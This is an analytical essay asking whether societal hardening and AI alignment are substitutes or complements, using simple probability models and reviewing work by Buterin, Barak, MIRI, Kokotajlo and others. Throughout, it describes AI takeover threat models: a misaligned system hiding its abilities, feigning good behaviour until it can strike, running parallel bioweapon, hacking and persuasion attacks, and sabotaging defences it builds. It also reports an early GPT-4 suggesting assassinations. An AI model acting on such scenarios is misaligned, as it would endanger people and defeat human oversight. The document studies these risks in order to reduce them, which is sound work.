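# Societal hardening and technical alignment: substitutes or complements?

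## What hardening and alignment are, and how to tell substitutes from complements

An advanced AI system could cause a catastrophe if it pursued aims that nobody meant it to have and society then failed to stop it. People who want to lower this risk can work on either condition. Alignment is technical work to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend, even when the systems could get away with not doing so. Hardening is work on society, such as patching software, detecting pathogens and strengthening institutions, that makes an attack less likely to succeed or do lasting harm. The two draw on many of the same funders and some of the same engineers, so it matters how progress on one affects the value of the other. Economists call two efforts substitutes if progress on one makes the other less valuable, and complements if it makes the other more valuable.

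### The two kinds of work

In much alignment work, developers collect people's judgements of a model's answers and train the model to give answers that those people would approve of. Other researchers look for ways to supervise a model on tasks that its supervisors cannot check unaided, for instance by having a second model search the first one's code for errors. Still others test whether a model behaves differently when it has reason to believe that nobody is watching. A filter that blocks a user's request for a weapon recipe is not alignment in this sense, because it does not change the model's aims.

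In the scenario considered here, a company uses its AI systems to do much of the work of improving AI. Capability then grows quickly, perhaps over months; researchers call the rate of this growth takeoff speed. One of the resulting systems has aims its developers did not intend. It behaves well while they could still retrain it or shut it down, then tries to take control when it has a fair chance of success. It might break into computer networks and copy itself there, steal money, deceive or recruit people, or threaten to release a pathogen. This ends in catastrophe only if the most capable systems are dangerously misaligned, which has probability m, and society's defences fail, which has probability d given such misalignment. The amount of effort put into alignment, A, mainly affects m, and the amount put into hardening, H, mainly affects d.

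Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, use the word "adaptation" for most of what hardening covers. They describe harm from AI as a chain in which someone develops a capability, it diffuses to users, someone uses it in a way that could do damage, an initial harm follows, and that harm has wider effects. They call work on the first two links, such as safety training or a restricted release, capability-modifying. Adaptation is anything that reduces the expected damage further down the chain while "holding fixed which AI capabilities are created and how they diffuse". It can make the harmful use harder (avoidance), stop the use from succeeding (defence), or limit the consequences if it succeeds (remedy). For example, a company can protect itself against criminals who use AI to write convincing fraudulent emails by keeping its staff's contact details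 off the web, training staff to recognise such emails, and planting false documents on its servers so that a thief cannot tell which ones to trust.

They give examples of hardening against larger dangers. For attacks on infrastructure, they list AI tools that find and patch software flaws, backup power for hospitals, and drills for restarting an electricity grid. For a gradual handover of power to AI decision-makers, they list rules that keep a human in the loop, such as a 2023 US Senate bill to stop autonomous AI from launching nuclear weapons. They use "resilience" to mean the capacity to keep adapting by identifying and assessing risks, finding and assessing responses, putting those responses in place, and measuring whether they work. They expect AI to strain this cycle because it may raise problems faster than institutions can implement solutions.

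Bernardi and colleagues' three worked examples don't include a sudden bid for control by one very capable system. The cyberattackers in their example are small non-state groups with AI help, so a measure that works against them may be far too weak against such a system. The line between hardening and alignment is also less clear than the chain suggests. Under "defence" against loss of control, Bernardi and colleagues include research to ensure that AI systems act as people wish even where people cannot supervise them. That work changes the model, so by the definitions above it is alignment.

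This definition of adaptation is about what else society can do when the AI is held fixed. It leaves out how the value of adaptation changes when the AI itself becomes safer.

### The test

The marginal value of an effort is how much one more unit of it, such as a million dollars or a year of one engineer's time, reduces the probability of catastrophe. Hardening and alignment are substitutes if the marginal value of hardening falls when alignment improves, and complements if it rises.

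The same test has a compact mathematical form. Let S(A, H) be the survival probability, meaning the probability that no catastrophe happens given the two amounts of effort. The marginal value of hardening is the derivative ∂S/∂H. The question is how this derivative changes as A grows, and the cross-derivative measures exactly that:

- ∂²S/∂A∂H < 0: substitutes
- ∂²S/∂A∂H > 0: complements

If the cross-derivative is zero, the efforts are independent, and a funder can judge each without knowing how the other is going.

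As a hypothetical example, suppose the risk of catastrophe is 40% with neither a hardening programme nor an alignment programme, 30% with hardening alone and 20% with alignment alone. Hardening alone therefore cuts the risk by 10 percentage points. If both programmes together bring the risk to 15%, adding hardening to alignment cuts it by only 5 points, so the two are substitutes. If both together bring it to 5%, adding hardening to alignment cuts it by 15 points, so they are complements.

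In the substitutes case, each programme reduces the other's value by the same 5 points. Alignment is worth 20 points without hardening (40% to 20%) and 15 points with it (30% to 15%), while hardening is worth 10 points without alignment (40% to 30%) and 5 points with it (20% to 15%). So if hardening makes alignment less urgent, alignment also weakens the case for hardening.

Whether hardening and alignment count as substitutes also depends on whether risk reduction is measured in proportions or percentage points. In the substitutes case, hardening cut the risk by a quarter both before alignment, from 40% to 30%, and after it, from 20% to 15%. Hardening therefore works equally well in proportional terms, but percentage points are what matter to a funder who wants to avert the catastrophe, and that reduction fell from 10 points to 5.

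The sign can also vary. Two efforts can be complements while there is little of either and substitutes once there is a lot. Nobody knows how fast takeoff will be, so the survival probability is an average over fast and slow cases, each with its own cross-derivative. Two people who agree about every case may still disagree about the overall sign because they weight the cases differently.

People often confuse this marginal claim with two stronger ones. The first is that one effort can fully replace the other. Road safety shows how the two claims differ. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a companion essay to the adaptation paper, credits the fall in road deaths since about 1970 to crumple zones, seatbelts and airbags together with speed limits, awareness campaigns and changed norms on drink-driving. A lower speed limit probably leaves fewer deadly crashes in which an airbag could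 help, which makes the two substitutes at the margin. But no number of airbags would make it safe to abolish speed limits. The two programmes in the invented numbers are also substitutes at the margin, yet either one alone leaves more risk than both together.

The other stronger claim is that all the money should go to one effort. Whether it should depends on what each effort costs and how quickly its returns diminish, as well as on the cross-derivative. If the next million dollars removes more risk when spent on alignment, it should go to alignment. But the return there will usually fall as the easier projects run out, until the next million does more good in hardening. Substitutes can therefore both deserve funding. Complements can justify putting a small budget into a single effort, if the other does nothing until the first has reached some minimum. The sign of the cross-derivative is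 one factor in how to divide a budget, and a later section shows how much it changes the division.

### What economists found when they asked the same question

Economists have studied the question formally since at least 1972, when Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished two ways that people can respond to a danger besides buying insurance. Self-protection lowers the probability of a loss, while self-insurance lowers its size if it occurs. In health, for example, *The Problem of the Uninsured* (Ehrlich and Yin, 2012) classes diet, exercise and safety at work as self-protection, and early detection of a serious illness as self-insurance because it makes the illness less severe. *National Adversity* (Ihori and McGuire, 2008) extended the categories from households to countries that spend on their own security.

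In *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Market Insurance within the Dual Theory of Choice*, Courbage (2001) restates Ehrlich and Becker's best-known result, that under expected utility theory market insurance and self-insurance are substitutes, but market insurance and self-protection could, surprisingly, be complements. Expected utility theory assumes that people weight the utility of each outcome by its probability. Ehrlich and Yin explain that whether market insurance and self-protection are complements depends largely on whether the insurer monitors people's precautions and rewards them with lower premiums. If it does, each precaution makes insurance cheaper, and people may take more precautions and buy more insurance.

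Alignment and hardening correspond to the other pair. If the bad event is the arrival of a dangerously misaligned system, alignment is self-protection against it and hardening is self-insurance. In Ehrlich and Yin's model, these two are substitutes when the amount of market insurance is held constant. The model has two states of health, good and bad. Spending on self-protection changes only the probability of the bad state, and spending on self-insurance changes only the loss suffered in it. Better self-protection makes the bad state less likely, so a dollar put aside for that state does less good on average, and a sensible person puts aside fewer dollars. This result depends largely on each kind of spending having only one effect. If a healthy diet also made medical treatment more effective, the two could be complements.

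Another reason not to rely too heavily on the correspondence is that hardening may do more to lower the chance that an attempted takeover succeeds than to reduce the harm from a successful one. If the bad event is the takeover itself, alignment and hardening are both self-protection, and two precautions against the same event can be either substitutes or complements.

Climate policy is a closer precedent, and Bernardi and colleagues also draw this comparison. Mitigation tackles the problem at its source by cutting greenhouse gas emissions. Adaptation, such as building flood defences or planting different crops, reduces the harm from the warming that still happens. Bernardi and colleagues cite an OECD estimate that adaptation receives 27% of climate finance. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, applied Ehrlich and Becker's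 distinction to this pair in *Adaptation and Mitigation Costs and the Linkages between Them*, part of its third assessment report. Mitigation makes worse climate outcomes less likely and adaptation makes them less severe. The two are substitutes because mitigation brings less benefit if more people can adapt, though the IPCC also allowed that adaptation might raise or lower the costs of mitigation. Kane and Shogren (2000), in *Linking Adaptation and Mitigation in Climate Change Policy*, took the same approach, in which people's own choices partly determine the risk they face. They warned that policies that ignore the links between the two strategies can make public programmes less effective, because conflicts between the strategies go unaddressed.

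The most direct treatment is *Can adaptation and mitigation be complements?* (Ingham, Ma and Ulph, 2013). People who call adaptation and mitigation complementary often mean that the best policy uses both, or that worse news about climate damage should lead to more of both. Simple economics supports each of these claims. In the technical sense, however, the two are complements if cheaper mitigation would make it best to do more of both. Across a range of models, Ingham and colleagues find that they are generally substitutes, but can be complements in a special case where the cost of adaptation depends on the amount of mitigation.

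Their definition starts from a fall in the cost of one effort, whereas the cross-derivative starts from a rise in the effort itself. The two tests give the same answer when a planner can spend as much as the benefits justify and neither effort changes the other's cost. Under a fixed budget they can give different answers, because a fall in one effort's cost also frees money to spend elsewhere.

Writing on AI often uses "complement" in the loose sense. Bernardi and colleagues call adaptation "a crucial complement to capability-modification" because safeguards on models can fail, some developers leave them off, and more and more actors will be able to afford to train capable models. These are good reasons to fund adaptation as well, but each makes adaptation more valuable where work on the model achieves less, which is an argument that the two are substitutes in the technical sense.

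The same looseness probably explains some of the apparent disagreement over climate. In *Adaptation Can Help Mitigation*, Bosello, Carraro and De Cian (2013) modeled the world economy and climate with a target for greenhouse gas concentrations, and concluded that mitigation and adaptation are "complements rather than substitutes". They found that the best plan invests early in mitigation and spends heavily on adaptation a few decades later, and that the option to adapt lowers the cost of mitigation without justifying delay. A plan that uses both in sequence passes the loose test for complements but may or may not pass the strict one. *Adapting to Climate Change*, in the magazine *Resources*, could describe the policies as "simultaneously complements and substitutes" without contradiction, because it meant that governments should pursue them jointly and that there are trade-offs between them.

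Other climate work does find something like strict complementarity, but it depends on thresholds. Yohe and Strzepek (2007), in *Adaptation and mitigation as complementary tools*, studied flooding along the Brahmaputra and the Ganges. They find that where climate change is smooth and manageable, mitigation makes adaptation better able to keep the rivers below a critical threshold that people can tolerate. Where the effects of climate change vary over time, mitigation may make adaptation less productive for some periods, and if the change is extreme, adaptation may fail.

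*Anticipating Climate Adaptation Limits* (Bierdel, 2025) describes how mitigation and adaptation can change from substitutes to complements as the climate gets drier. Irrigation brings little return when there is no drought, and more when the land is mildly dry and there is still plenty of water to pump. When the land is severely dry, the local water runs down, extraction costs rise faster than the benefits of irrigation, and the return falls again. Bierdel shows that the same pattern holds for a planner who sets adaptation spending for a whole economy. While the return is still rising with dryness, mitigation makes adaptation less valuable by keeping the climate milder, so the two are substitutes. Once the return is falling, mitigation makes adaptation more valuable by bringing conditions back into the range where it works, so they are complements.

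The hump may carry over to AI, since defences that hold against a moderately capable misaligned system might be useless against a much stronger one. The climate results don't show where on such a curve society would be. Unlike a flood, a system trying to take control would search for the weakest point in the defences. Aligned AI systems could also do much of the work of hardening, which is a more direct link than the one between lower emissions and building flood defences. Ingham and colleagues found that complementarity was possible with this kind of link.

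Three views of alignment and hardening follow from different assumptions about these links. The first is that hardening compensates for failed alignment, so each effort is worth less the better the other goes. The second is that hardening is worth little unless the leading AI systems are aligned, because a misaligned system far ahead of the rest could defeat almost any defence, and only aligned systems could build defences strong enough to matter. The third is that hardening gives researchers more time to work on alignment, so it is worth more the better their research is.

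## The view that hardening covers for failed alignment

People who hold this view expect alignment to fail at least sometimes, and want a society that can survive when it does. One reason to expect failures, which Großmann (2026) gives in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, is that no general procedure can certify that a complex AI system will behave as intended in every situation it might face. For some kinds of system the question is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. These worst-case results don't show that any particular system is misaligned or even hard to check, but they suggest that developers will keep releasing systems with some chance of misalignment.

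### Defences against a superhuman attacker

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin makes the most detailed case that society could withstand a misaligned AI. *AI 2027* is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025 as their best guess about how superhuman AI will arrive. In its darker ending, an AI called Consensus-1 covers the land with factories and solar panels until people get in its way. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen quiet-spreading biological weapons and lets them infect almost everyone. It then triggers them with a chemical spray and uses drones to kill the survivors.

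Buterin's main objection is that the leading AI in the scenario gains enormous economic and destructive power within a few years, while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they were. Yet in the same scenario, medicine has cured cancer and aging by 2029. If the strongest AI can turn forests into factories by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and filters. He grants that today's governments would be too slow to deploy many of his countermeasures, but argues that a world with the scenario's technology would be different from today's.

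Buterin starts with the bioweapons. Better ventilation, filters and germicidal ultraviolet light might cut airborne transmission fourfold. Tests that tell people within hours that they are infected might cut it another threefold, if those people then stay at home, and even crude ways of boosting the immune defences of the airways might add a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these give an 18-fold cut. Buterin puts the total at "perhaps 10-20x", which he thinks is enough to stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, even measles. These figures are guesses, and the low end may not be enough for measles. By the usual estimate, one case infects 12 to 18 people in a population without immunity, so a tenfold cut would leave it spreading slowly. His other measure, which doesn't depend on these estimates, is equipment that continually sequences genetic material from the environment. It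 could pick up an unfamiliar virus, so a pathogen designed to spread quietly would probably be detected before it had reached everyone.

Buterin argues that an AI that already holds a powerful position has a lot to lose, so it may not attempt such an attack if it would probably fail even in part. He doesn't claim that people would come through one unharmed. He concedes that his biological measures don't cover mosquito-sized killer drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of the usual molecules), but he doubts that either could bring the same sudden and complete victory.

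Buterin says he is more optimistic about defending against hacking than most security experts. An AI that finds software flaws is very dangerous if only the attacker has it. If developers have similar tools, they can find and fix the flaws before they release the code. Buterin expects flaws to persist where security matters little, or where it is hard to work out what people want a program to do, but he thinks critical systems could become very hard to break into. His evidence in 2025 was thin, consisting of a trend line of falling bug rates from a survey by an AI research tool.

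Developments since then give Buterin some support. In September, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) called the recent surge in AI-discovered vulnerabilities a good example of AI helping defenders more than attackers. He expects the number to keep rising and then to fall as the AIs run out of vulnerabilities to find, which is close to the end state that Buterin describes. But Schneier also warns that AI tools can work out from a patch how to attack any machine that hasn't installed it, so it is no longer safe to delay patching at all. Hospitals and small government offices that patch slowly may be worse off during the transition, and nobody knows how long it will last.

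Defences are also useless if a persuasive enough AI convinces people that they don't need any. Buterin would counter this with a more fragmented internet, which no single persuader could easily dominate, and with AI assistants that run on people's own devices and act in their interests. Each person would then have help from an AI only slightly weaker than the super-persuader. He admits that few people would have such an assistant in time if superhuman AI came soon, but thinks it might be enough to equip the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make the key decisions. This seems his weakest argument. His working example is a Taiwanese phone app that checks messages for bad links and false rumours, which is far less capable than the assistants he needs.

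Buterin says his collective defences depend on three conditions. Local authorities that the leading AI doesn't control must run physical security. That AI must be unable to hack every region's defences at once, and it must not dominate the flow of information so thoroughly that nobody prepares. He distrusts the plan of building one aligned AI ahead of all rivals, because nobody could resist that AI if it turned out to be misaligned. He still thinks alignment work is good, and would like superintelligent AI to come later. Kokotajlo and others replied, in the online discussion *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, that the world's most powerful AIs have to be aligned, which is the starting point of the second view.

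### Relative power and physical limits

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, makes a more general argument for a similar conclusion in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025). He argues that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence because the damage an agent can do depends on its relative rather than absolute power. His example is North Korea, which has more than 50 nuclear bombs by the estimate he uses. A country with those weapons might have ruled the world two hundred years ago, but North Korea today is poor and isolated.

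Barak then treats intelligence as a resource, measured roughly in computing power, that people can use for attack, defence or ordinary business. Order holds today because the world spends far more on policing and defence than criminals, terrorists and rogue states spend on attack. AI will make both sides more effective, perhaps by different factors, but both factors are finite, so defenders with a large enough share of the computing power should be able to keep order. He also expects the difficulty of an attack to grow faster than the damage it does. Killing a thousand people in one attack is much harder than killing the same number in many small ones, and killing everyone would be extremely hard.

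Barak says his argument requires more than one superintelligence, because a lone one that wanted to destroy humanity would succeed. He also requires the aligned superintelligences to outweigh the unaligned ones. His argument therefore applies to a world where alignment mostly succeeds but sometimes fails. If all the leading developers used the same flawed training method, most superintelligent systems might share the flaw, and the aligned ones would no longer outweigh the rest. That case is closer to the event with probability m, in which the most capable systems are dangerously misaligned. His argument also implies that d, the chance that society's defences then fail, depends partly on how many other AI systems are aligned.

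Some defences do not depend on having a friendly superintelligence. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) builds on work at RAND, a US research organisation, on physical and mathematical limits that no intelligence can get around. Engineers could build autonomous machines that obey only commands with cryptographic authorisation, which their hardware would check. Power stations could have physical shutdown controls that only people can operate. An AI without a reliable way to attack would have to try methods with a real chance of failure or detection, such as persuading people to help it.

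Gruetzemacher divides losses of control into those where regaining it would be impossible and those where it would be "extremely costly". Hardening can move a scenario from the first group to the second. That may not be enough to avoid a catastrophe, because in the most severe incidents he considers, governments would shut down power and production and accept catastrophic damage to prevent something worse. So he also wants to make the shutdown survivable, with resilient supplies of food and medicine and spare power capacity. Leaders might be more willing to order a shutdown if they knew people could survive it. He shares Buterin's hope that strong defences would deter an AI from attacking. Nobody has tested these proposals against a capable AI adversary.

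### Resilience as an extra layer

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue for resilience in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare it with nonproliferation, which tries to keep dangerous AI capabilities away from people who would misuse them. Nuclear nonproliferation was at least somewhat enforceable because enriched uranium is hard to get. But the techniques for building AI are well known, and models that anyone can download trail the most advanced ones by only months. Governments that relied on restricting access would have to keep tightening their controls, and a single discovery that made training cheaper could undo the effort. Resilience is less brittle because it spreads defences across society.

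Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is computer security. When worms spread across the internet and did billions of dollars of damage, the response was better browsers and operating systems, automated testing, faster patching and rewards for people who reported flaws. Some automated tools could find flaws on a scale no person could match, and although anyone could download these tools, they were used mainly for defense, partly because defenders had better access to the systems they were testing. For biological attacks, Kapoor and Narayanan would work on the steps after an attacker has the information, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. They admit that governments have done little of this, because it takes many agencies and legislators acting together.

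The attackers in these examples are people, with or without AI help. Patched software would also obstruct a misaligned AI, but one far more capable than the defenders could look for flaws that no criminal gang would find. Kapoor and Narayanan's argument is therefore stronger evidence about misuse than about d.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) make a milder claim in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an international expert review of the evidence. They describe resilience as a further layer of protection that complements technical safeguards. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) compared the layers to slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places, with societal resilience as the last slice. For example, stronger log-in checks make a cyberattack less likely to succeed, divided networks limit its spread, offline backups let the victim rebuild, and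 incident reports help others prepare.

Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence on how well most such measures work in an AI context, and they are unsure whether better AI will favour defenders. Google's Big Sleep agent, which searches for unknown software flaws, reportedly foiled an attempt to exploit one in 2025, but similar tools can help attackers. In biology, one study they cite suggests that attackers already have the advantage and that AI may widen it, which counts against Buterin's optimism. These doubts weaken their claim less than his, because a layer of defence can be worth having even if it catches only some of what gets past the others.

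### Why the product model makes them substitutes

All these arguments fit one simple model. Since a catastrophe requires both misalignment and failed defences, its probability is

p = m × d

Hardening and alignment are substitutes in absolute terms, even though the risk is m multiplied by d. Suppose, with invented numbers, that m is 0.5 and a hardening programme would halve d from 0.8 to 0.4. The risk falls from 40% to 20%, so the programme prevents 20 percentage points of risk. If alignment research had already reduced m to 0.1, the same programme would take the risk from 8% to 4% and prevent only 4 points. Progress on alignment therefore makes resilience less necessary in the sense that the same programme prevents fewer points of risk, though it still halves the risk that remains.

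Substitutes always reduce each other's benefit. Lowering m from 0.5 to 0.1 prevents 32 percentage points of risk when d is 0.8, but only 16 once hardening has lowered d to 0.4.

The result doesn't depend on these particular numbers. If alignment affects only m and hardening affects only d, the survival probability is S = 1 − m(A) × d(H), and its cross-derivative is

∂²S/∂A∂H = −m′(A) × d′(H)

More alignment work lowers m and more hardening lowers d, so both slopes are negative and their product is positive. The minus sign in front of the product makes the cross-derivative negative, so alignment work and hardening are substitutes at every level of effort where both still have some effect.

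Reducing catastrophic risk by 4 points would still be a remarkable achievement for any programme. In this model, hardening loses all its value only if m reaches zero, and Großmann's argument that nobody can guarantee alignment in general suggests that m won't.

Deterrence makes hardening more valuable without changing the sign. The probability d is the chance that a misaligned AI attacks multiplied by the chance that the attack succeeds. If hardening cuts the chance of success from 0.8 to 0.4 and the chance of an attack from 1 to 0.7, d falls from 0.8 to 0.28. With m at 0.5, hardening then prevents 26 percentage points of risk, compared with 20 if it didn't deter attacks. Some of that gain may be temporary, because a deterred AI is still misaligned and may attack later if its prospects improve.

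### When both layers fail together

The usual ways of estimating d may not account for the fact that d is conditional on misalignment. For example, a power company can test how often its defences stop ordinary hackers, but whatever caused the misalignment may also have weakened those defences.

Suppose, again as an illustration, that each layer would fail with probability 0.1 if nothing linked them. Multiplying gives a risk of 1%. Now add a common cause that brings down both layers at once with probability c = 0.05. The risk becomes

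p = c + (1 − c) × m × d = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 0.1

which is about 6%. Here m and d are the failure rates when the common cause is absent. Once it is included, the leading systems are misaligned in 14.5% of cases and the defences fail in about 41% of those, four times the rate that a test under ordinary conditions would suggest.

Defensive AI is the most obvious candidate for a common cause of failure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that "powerful, aligned AI" will be needed to secure infrastructure and protect against rogue agents in real time (quoted in Willison 2026). If the defending AI is a copy of the attacking one, or came out of the same flawed training, a single mistake could both produce the attacker and disable the defence. A sudden jump in capability might also make alignment methods and defences outdated at the same time. Defences can also share a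 weakness. Bengio and colleagues recall that after Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports resumed operations fairly quickly, but flights stayed delayed because airline staff couldn't get to work by road or rail.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, studied whether alignment techniques share the same failures. They point out that ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if they were perfectly correlated. They then compared seven techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them. Three of the techniques are easy to add to current training: having people rate a model's answers, having an AI rate them according to written principles, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. Five of the seven conditions threaten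 all three, including early deception by the model and very large or sudden gains in capability. Only one of the seven techniques, Scientist AI, avoids the problem of a model generalising badly from its alignment training. It would build a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own, and that system would probably be much less capable for the foreseeable future.

This was a theoretical exercise based on judgement, and Dung and Mai call it highly exploratory. They studied ways of training and designing models, not hardening, so their results can't show how often alignment and society's defences would fail together. The results do suggest that m may be higher than a developer using several techniques believes. In the product model, a higher m makes hardening more valuable. Their reasoning also suggests that an unreliable layer can be worth more than a reliable one if it fails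 for different reasons. If one technique fails 10% of the time, a second that fails whenever the first does adds nothing, while an independent defence that fails 80% of the time still cuts the risk by a fifth.

Alignment and hardening are still substitutes when they share a fixed common cause of failure. In the example, the common cause reduces the benefit of each by 5% and leaves 5 points of risk that neither can reduce. Halving d would lower the risk by about half a point, while removing the common cause would lower it by almost 5. A funder in that position should first look for ways to make the defences independent, such as using AI systems from different developers or physical controls that involve no AI.

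Alignment work can make hardening more valuable if it also reduces the common cause. The benefit of hardening is proportional to (1 − c) × m, so it rises when alignment increases 1 − c by a larger proportion than it reduces m. If c is 0.05, eliminating it would raise the benefit by only about 5%, and the two would remain substitutes if alignment also cut m by more than 5%. Making them complements takes a large common cause. In a deliberately extreme example, alignment work reduces c from 0.4 to 0.1 and m from 0.5 to 0.4. Halving d from 0.8 to 0.4 then prevents 14.4 points of risk instead of 12, so the two are complements. A central question for anyone who holds the first view is therefore whether the AI systems that guard society would fail along with the ones that threaten it.

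### Misuse of aligned AI

The product model also leaves out catastrophes that people cause on purpose. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes the "bad principal problem". An aligned AI does what its principal, the person or organisation it serves, wants. Better aligning an AI to a totalitarian government makes it a more dependable tool for mass surveillance. A thief can also retrain a stolen model to serve him, and the paper cites researchers who largely removed a model's safety features for a few hundred dollars. One remedy it suggests is using AI to harden society against such misuse, for example by patching software before an attacker can exploit it.

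Alignment can reduce misuse as well. A model that follows its developer's wishes will refuse to help a user with a bioweapon if the developer wants it to. This protection depends on whose wishes the model is trained to follow. Guest and colleagues describe an early version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to be as helpful as possible to users but not yet to be harmless. When a tester posed as an anti-AI radical, the model suggested assassinating leading figures in AI and named them.

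These effects change how much hardening reduces risk. Suppose there is a 20% chance that somebody tries to cause a catastrophe with help from capable AI, and hardening cuts the chance of success from 50% to 25%. Hardening then lowers the risk of catastrophe by 5 percentage points. That reduction falls to 2.5 points if alignment leads models to refuse and halves the chance of an attempt, and rises to 10 if alignment makes models more reliable for malicious owners and doubles the chance of an attempt. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones.

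Misuse can reverse the sign even if alignment has no effect on it. Let y be the probability of surviving misuse, and suppose that y depends only on hardening. It could also include surviving the unintended harms that Großmann expects when many individually aligned systems compete and interact. To survive overall, society must escape both a takeover by misaligned AI and a catastrophe from misuse:

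S = (1 − m × d) × y

In this formula, the benefit of lowering m is proportional to d × y. Hardening lowers d, so alignment has less to prevent. But hardening also raises y, and preventing a takeover is worth more in a world that would otherwise survive. Hardening and alignment are complements when y rises proportionally faster than d falls, and substitutes when d falls proportionally faster.

The table illustrates each case. In both, alignment lowers m from 0.5 to 0.1. In the first, hardening works mainly against misuse, raising y from 0.5 to 0.9 while d falls only from 0.8 to 0.7. In the second, it works mainly against misaligned AI, lowering d from 0.8 to 0.4 while y rises only from 0.9 to 0.95.

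| Chance of survival (invented numbers) | Hardening mainly stops misuse | Hardening mainly stops misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Neither programme | 30.0% | 54.0% |
| Alignment only | 46.0% | 82.8% |
| Hardening only | 58.5% | 76.0% |
| Both programmes | 83.7% | 91.2% |
| Gain from alignment without hardening | 16.0 points | 28.8 points |
| Gain from alignment with hardening | 25.2 points | 15.2 points |
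| Result | Complements | Substitutes |

The first case assumes a 50% chance of dying from misuse, which is very pessimistic. If y starts at 0.9, it can rise by at most a ninth, so hardening and alignment can be complements only if hardening lowers d by less than 10%. Somebody who thinks that misuse is a modest risk and that defences would often stop a misaligned AI, as Buterin hopes, should therefore regard the two as substitutes. But if defences stop terrorists and do nothing against a misaligned superintelligence, y rises while d stays the same, and any rise in y makes the two complements.

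## The view that hardening is worth little unless leading systems are aligned

The product model assumes that hardening lowers d, the chance that society's defences fail against misaligned AI. People who hold the second view doubt that hardening lowers d by much. They think either that a misaligned superintelligence would get past any defence or that the defences would be no more trustworthy than the AIs that built them.

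### Why defences might not hold

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied alignment for about two decades, makes the most sweeping case for this view in *The Problem* (2025). As a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, it imagines a small nation of brilliant scientists working around the clock at ten thousand times human speed. Each week would give them about two hundred years of thinking time. Experiments would slow them down, but people who can run only a few tests learn to manage with them, as the designers of space probes do. MIRI also expects a superintelligence to favour tiny machines or engineered microbes, which can run experiments and carry out attacks far faster than anything built on a human scale.

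A misaligned leading system would hide its abilities until it could strike decisively, and it could prepare many attacks at once, of which only one has to work. The ability to prepare many attacks matters most for hardening. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI can try a pathogen, a cyberattack and mass persuasion, and that each independently has a 50% chance of success. The defences hold only if all three attacks fail, so d, the chance that the defences fail, is 87.5%. Halving one attack's chance of success lowers d only to about 81%, while halving all three lowers it to about 58%. If there is also a fourth method that nobody has anticipated and that always works, d is 100% whatever people do about the other three.

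*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* uses the term "single domain theorem" for the claim that an attacker who can win in one domain defeats the whole defence if that domain is sufficient for takeover. It rates biology as strongly favouring attackers today and computer security as moderately favouring them, but presents both ratings as speculative.

The defence threshold is the capability level above which a misaligned AI could defeat society's defences at the time. Hardening raises the threshold, but MIRI expects a superintelligence to be far above it even so. Its research leaders put the chance of extinction at more than 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. They don't conclude that money for hardening should go to alignment instead, because they think the field is nowhere near a solution and that plans to have unaligned AIs do the alignment research are unsound.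 MIRI wants a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence, starting with an "off switch", meaning the monitoring and legal systems that governments would need to shut down the most advanced AI projects.

MIRI relies on an analogy with chess, where even the best human players lose to a program running on a laptop. But in chess both players start with the same pieces. In a conflict with AI, people would start with nearly all the world's factories, weapons and legal authority. It is an open question how much an AI's intelligence could make up for starting with so little.

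Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the writers of the *AI 2027* scenario, replies to Buterin in *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, the July 2025 discussion of Buterin's essay. He argues that if the first superintelligence is deceptive, and both its developer and the US government trust it, it will be more skilled than its opponents and in a stronger position. He agrees that careful preparation could foil any particular attack, such as the scenario's bioweapons, and that real events would probably be messier than the scenario. He also accepts that Buterin's measures might prevent a sudden, total victory, but he denies that they would stop the AI from winning the war that followed. France might have a power grid that no AI could hack, but it would still have to beat an army of robots and drones built by the world's two largest economies.

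### Who would build the defences

Buterin expects the second-strongest AI to protect people from the strongest. Kokotajlo asks who would own the second-strongest AI and whether it would be aligned. In the darker ending of *AI 2027*, the fictional American company OpenBrain and its Chinese rival DeepCent both build misaligned systems. Kokotajlo imagines that the leading companies then buy their competitors, partner with them or drive them out of business, and that by 2029 almost every new technology comes from OpenBrain's or DeepCent's AIs. Buterin thinks people would by then have wearable devices that protect them from any infection. Kokotajlo replies that the only AIs able to develop such a device would sabotage it if that helped their plans.

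He makes the same objection to Buterin's proposal that AI assistants protect people from persuasion. No other company would have a trustworthy AI nearly as capable as OpenBrain's misaligned one. DeepCent might have a capable AI, but it would also be misaligned, and American leaders wouldn't trust a Chinese assistant anyway.

Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, puts the objection more generally. In the scenario, every defensive technology comes from AI, and the best AIs all belong to one coalition. Those AIs could fail to invent a defence that would block a takeover, or could produce a poor version of it. Having more companies might not help, because they would all train their systems with similar methods on similar data, and the systems could end up with the same flaws. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith also argues that hardening the world against superintelligent attack will probably require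 trustworthy, superhuman AI labour.

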